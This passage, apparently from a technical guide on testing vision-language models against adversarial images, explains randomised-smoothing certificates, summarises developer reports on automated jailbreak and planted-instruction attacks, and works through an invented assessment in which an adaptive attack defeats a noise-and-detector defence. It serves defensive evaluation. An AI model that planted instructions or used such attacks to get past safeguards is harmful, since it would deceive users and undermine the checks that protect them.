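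A tester who sees any of these signs can run the attack for more steps and from more starting points, try a different approximation, or search without gradients. An attack that shows none of these signs may still not be the strongest possible.

### What a certificate guarantees

Testing can show that a defence fails but never that no attack exists. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated size can change a result. The most scalable way to get one is randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier $f$ with a vote over noisy copies of the picture:

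$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+n)=c\big), \qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose that the winning label gets a share $p$ of the vote, with $p$ above one half. Moving the picture by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but a short move leaves the old and new clouds mostly overlapping. In the worst case, the label's new share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

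where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The label keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, which is true for every perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The operator can only estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee has a small stated chance of being wrong. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25, which is heavy noise of about 64 steps out of 255, and every noisy copy gets the same label. At 99.9 per cent confidence, 100 copies certify a radius of 0.38 and 100,000 copies certify a radius of 0.95, so a thousand times the computing makes the radius only two and a half times as large.

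That radius is also small. It limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and a perturbation that moves every value of LLaVA-1.5's input by 8/255 has a length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{338{,}688} \approx 18.3$$

or 19 times the larger radius. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of length 0.95 is less than half a step per value. The certificate also promises only that the label stays the same, and the label may have been wrong to begin with.

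*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the idea to an encoder's features and guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed versions. It also trains a network to remove noise before the encoder, which strengthens the guarantee. If a classifier compares the embedding with captions, this can also guarantee its label. When the embedding can turn by at most an angle $\theta$, its angle to any caption changes by at most $\theta$, so the classifier still chooses the right caption if its original angle to that caption was smaller than its angle to every other by more than $2\theta$.

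A language model gives no such margin. It may respond very differently to two nearby sets of vectors, and each word it writes becomes input for the next, so a small change that turns "Sorry" into "Sure" can change the whole answer. Taking a vote across noisy copies of a picture doesn't directly help either, because 100 copies can produce 100 different sentences.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using a classifier to sort each answer into a category, such as harmful or harmless, and certifying the category. The guarantee therefore depends on the classifier, and if it mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the certificate applies to the wrong category. Smoothing also usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for a large model, so the paper works out how the radius shrinks with fewer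 samples.

Jain and colleagues conclude that certification works best for separate perception components, and that guaranteeing the whole path from image to written answer is still difficult. None of these guarantees covers a request written in an image, because adding the words changes the pixels by far more than the certified radius.

### What the developers report

Outsiders can't run a white-box test on a closed model, so they depend on what its developer publishes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on vision, which reports tests using forbidden requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a decline on hateful content was not statistically significant. The tests date from the launch of ChatGPT Agent, and the section doesn't mention computed perturbations. Zhao, Li and colleagues filled part of that gap with outside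 tests, in which such perturbations made Astra misdescribe pictures about half the time.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests are closer to the procedure above. In one, attackers adjust to Astra's answers over several turns. When they are allowed $n$ attempts, Astra passes only if it resists all $n$. These attackers differed from the ones used in training. But the description doesn't mention images, so it is unclear whether any attacker could alter one.

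Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how much an adaptive attacker matters. Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker to plant instructions in coding tasks, and later trained a stronger version, for longer and on more varied attacks. Both had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against models with reasoning on. The probes check what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

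| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task.

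In the stronger test, every successful attack against Fable 5.1 occurred when Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a cybersecurity filter flags a request, gave the answer. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The filter had therefore exposed users to a different harm from the one it was meant to prevent, and a tester who attacked only the main model would have missed this.

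The coding attacks are text, so Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a screen are more relevant to vision encoders. In those tests, the automated attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. In a separate browser test, some of the attacks reached the model through screenshots, and none succeeded in 110 scenarios with the strongest safeguards on. The true success rate could still be as high as 2.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The attackers had prepared these attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, so the test measures how well the attacks transfer to another model, not how well attackers can adapt them. The card's table of contents lists no test of perturbed images.

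Anthropic lists vision among the improvements in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures for 5.1 may not apply to these models, which need new tests.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to give essential information on the model's limitations, mitigations and safety performance. The model accepts text, audio, images, video and code, so an overall safety score would not show how it handles an altered image. The outside evidence again comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues, who tested the later Gemini 3.8 Flash.

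An outsider can test a closed model with images made using surrogate models, with written requests, and by trying repeatedly. The attacks that succeed give only a lower limit on how vulnerable the model is. Without the weights, outsiders cannot check whether a low success rate reflects a robust encoder, a separate filter or a poor surrogate. Developers could settle this by publishing white-box results or letting independent testers compute gradients.

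### A worked verdict

Suppose a company releases an open model with a new defence that adds random noise to each picture and blocks pictures whose embeddings change unusually as a result. The company reports that the defence cuts jailbreaks from 62 to 4 per cent. An assessor repeats the company's test on 400 harmful requests and adds the tests it left out. All the numbers here are invented.

| Test | No defence | With defence |
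|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with an ordinary photograph, answered | 6% | 5% |
| Old attack, 8/255 | 62% | 4% |
| Adaptive attack, 8/255 | 62% | 47% |
| Adaptive attack, 16/255 | 74% | 63% |
| Adaptive attack, no limit | 93% | 91% |
| Request written in the picture | 38% | 37% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 8% |

The adaptive attack averages over the noise and includes the detector in its objective. Its success rate rises steadily with the budget to nearly 100 per cent, so there is no sign that the search failed. With 400 requests, the 47 per cent figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

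At 8/255, the attack raises the undefended model's rate 56 points above its level with an ordinary photograph, and the defended model's rate 42 points. The defence therefore removes a quarter of the attack's effect, whereas the company's own test suggested it removed all of it. It gives no measurable protection against written requests. It also lowers the model's accuracy by 2.5 points and makes it refuse five more of every hundred harmless requests.

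The assessor should reject the claim that the model resists perturbed images, because anyone can download the defence and attack it. On a closed service, the noise and detector might still be worth running for a while against people who reuse old perturbed images, if the operator can accept the extra refusals.
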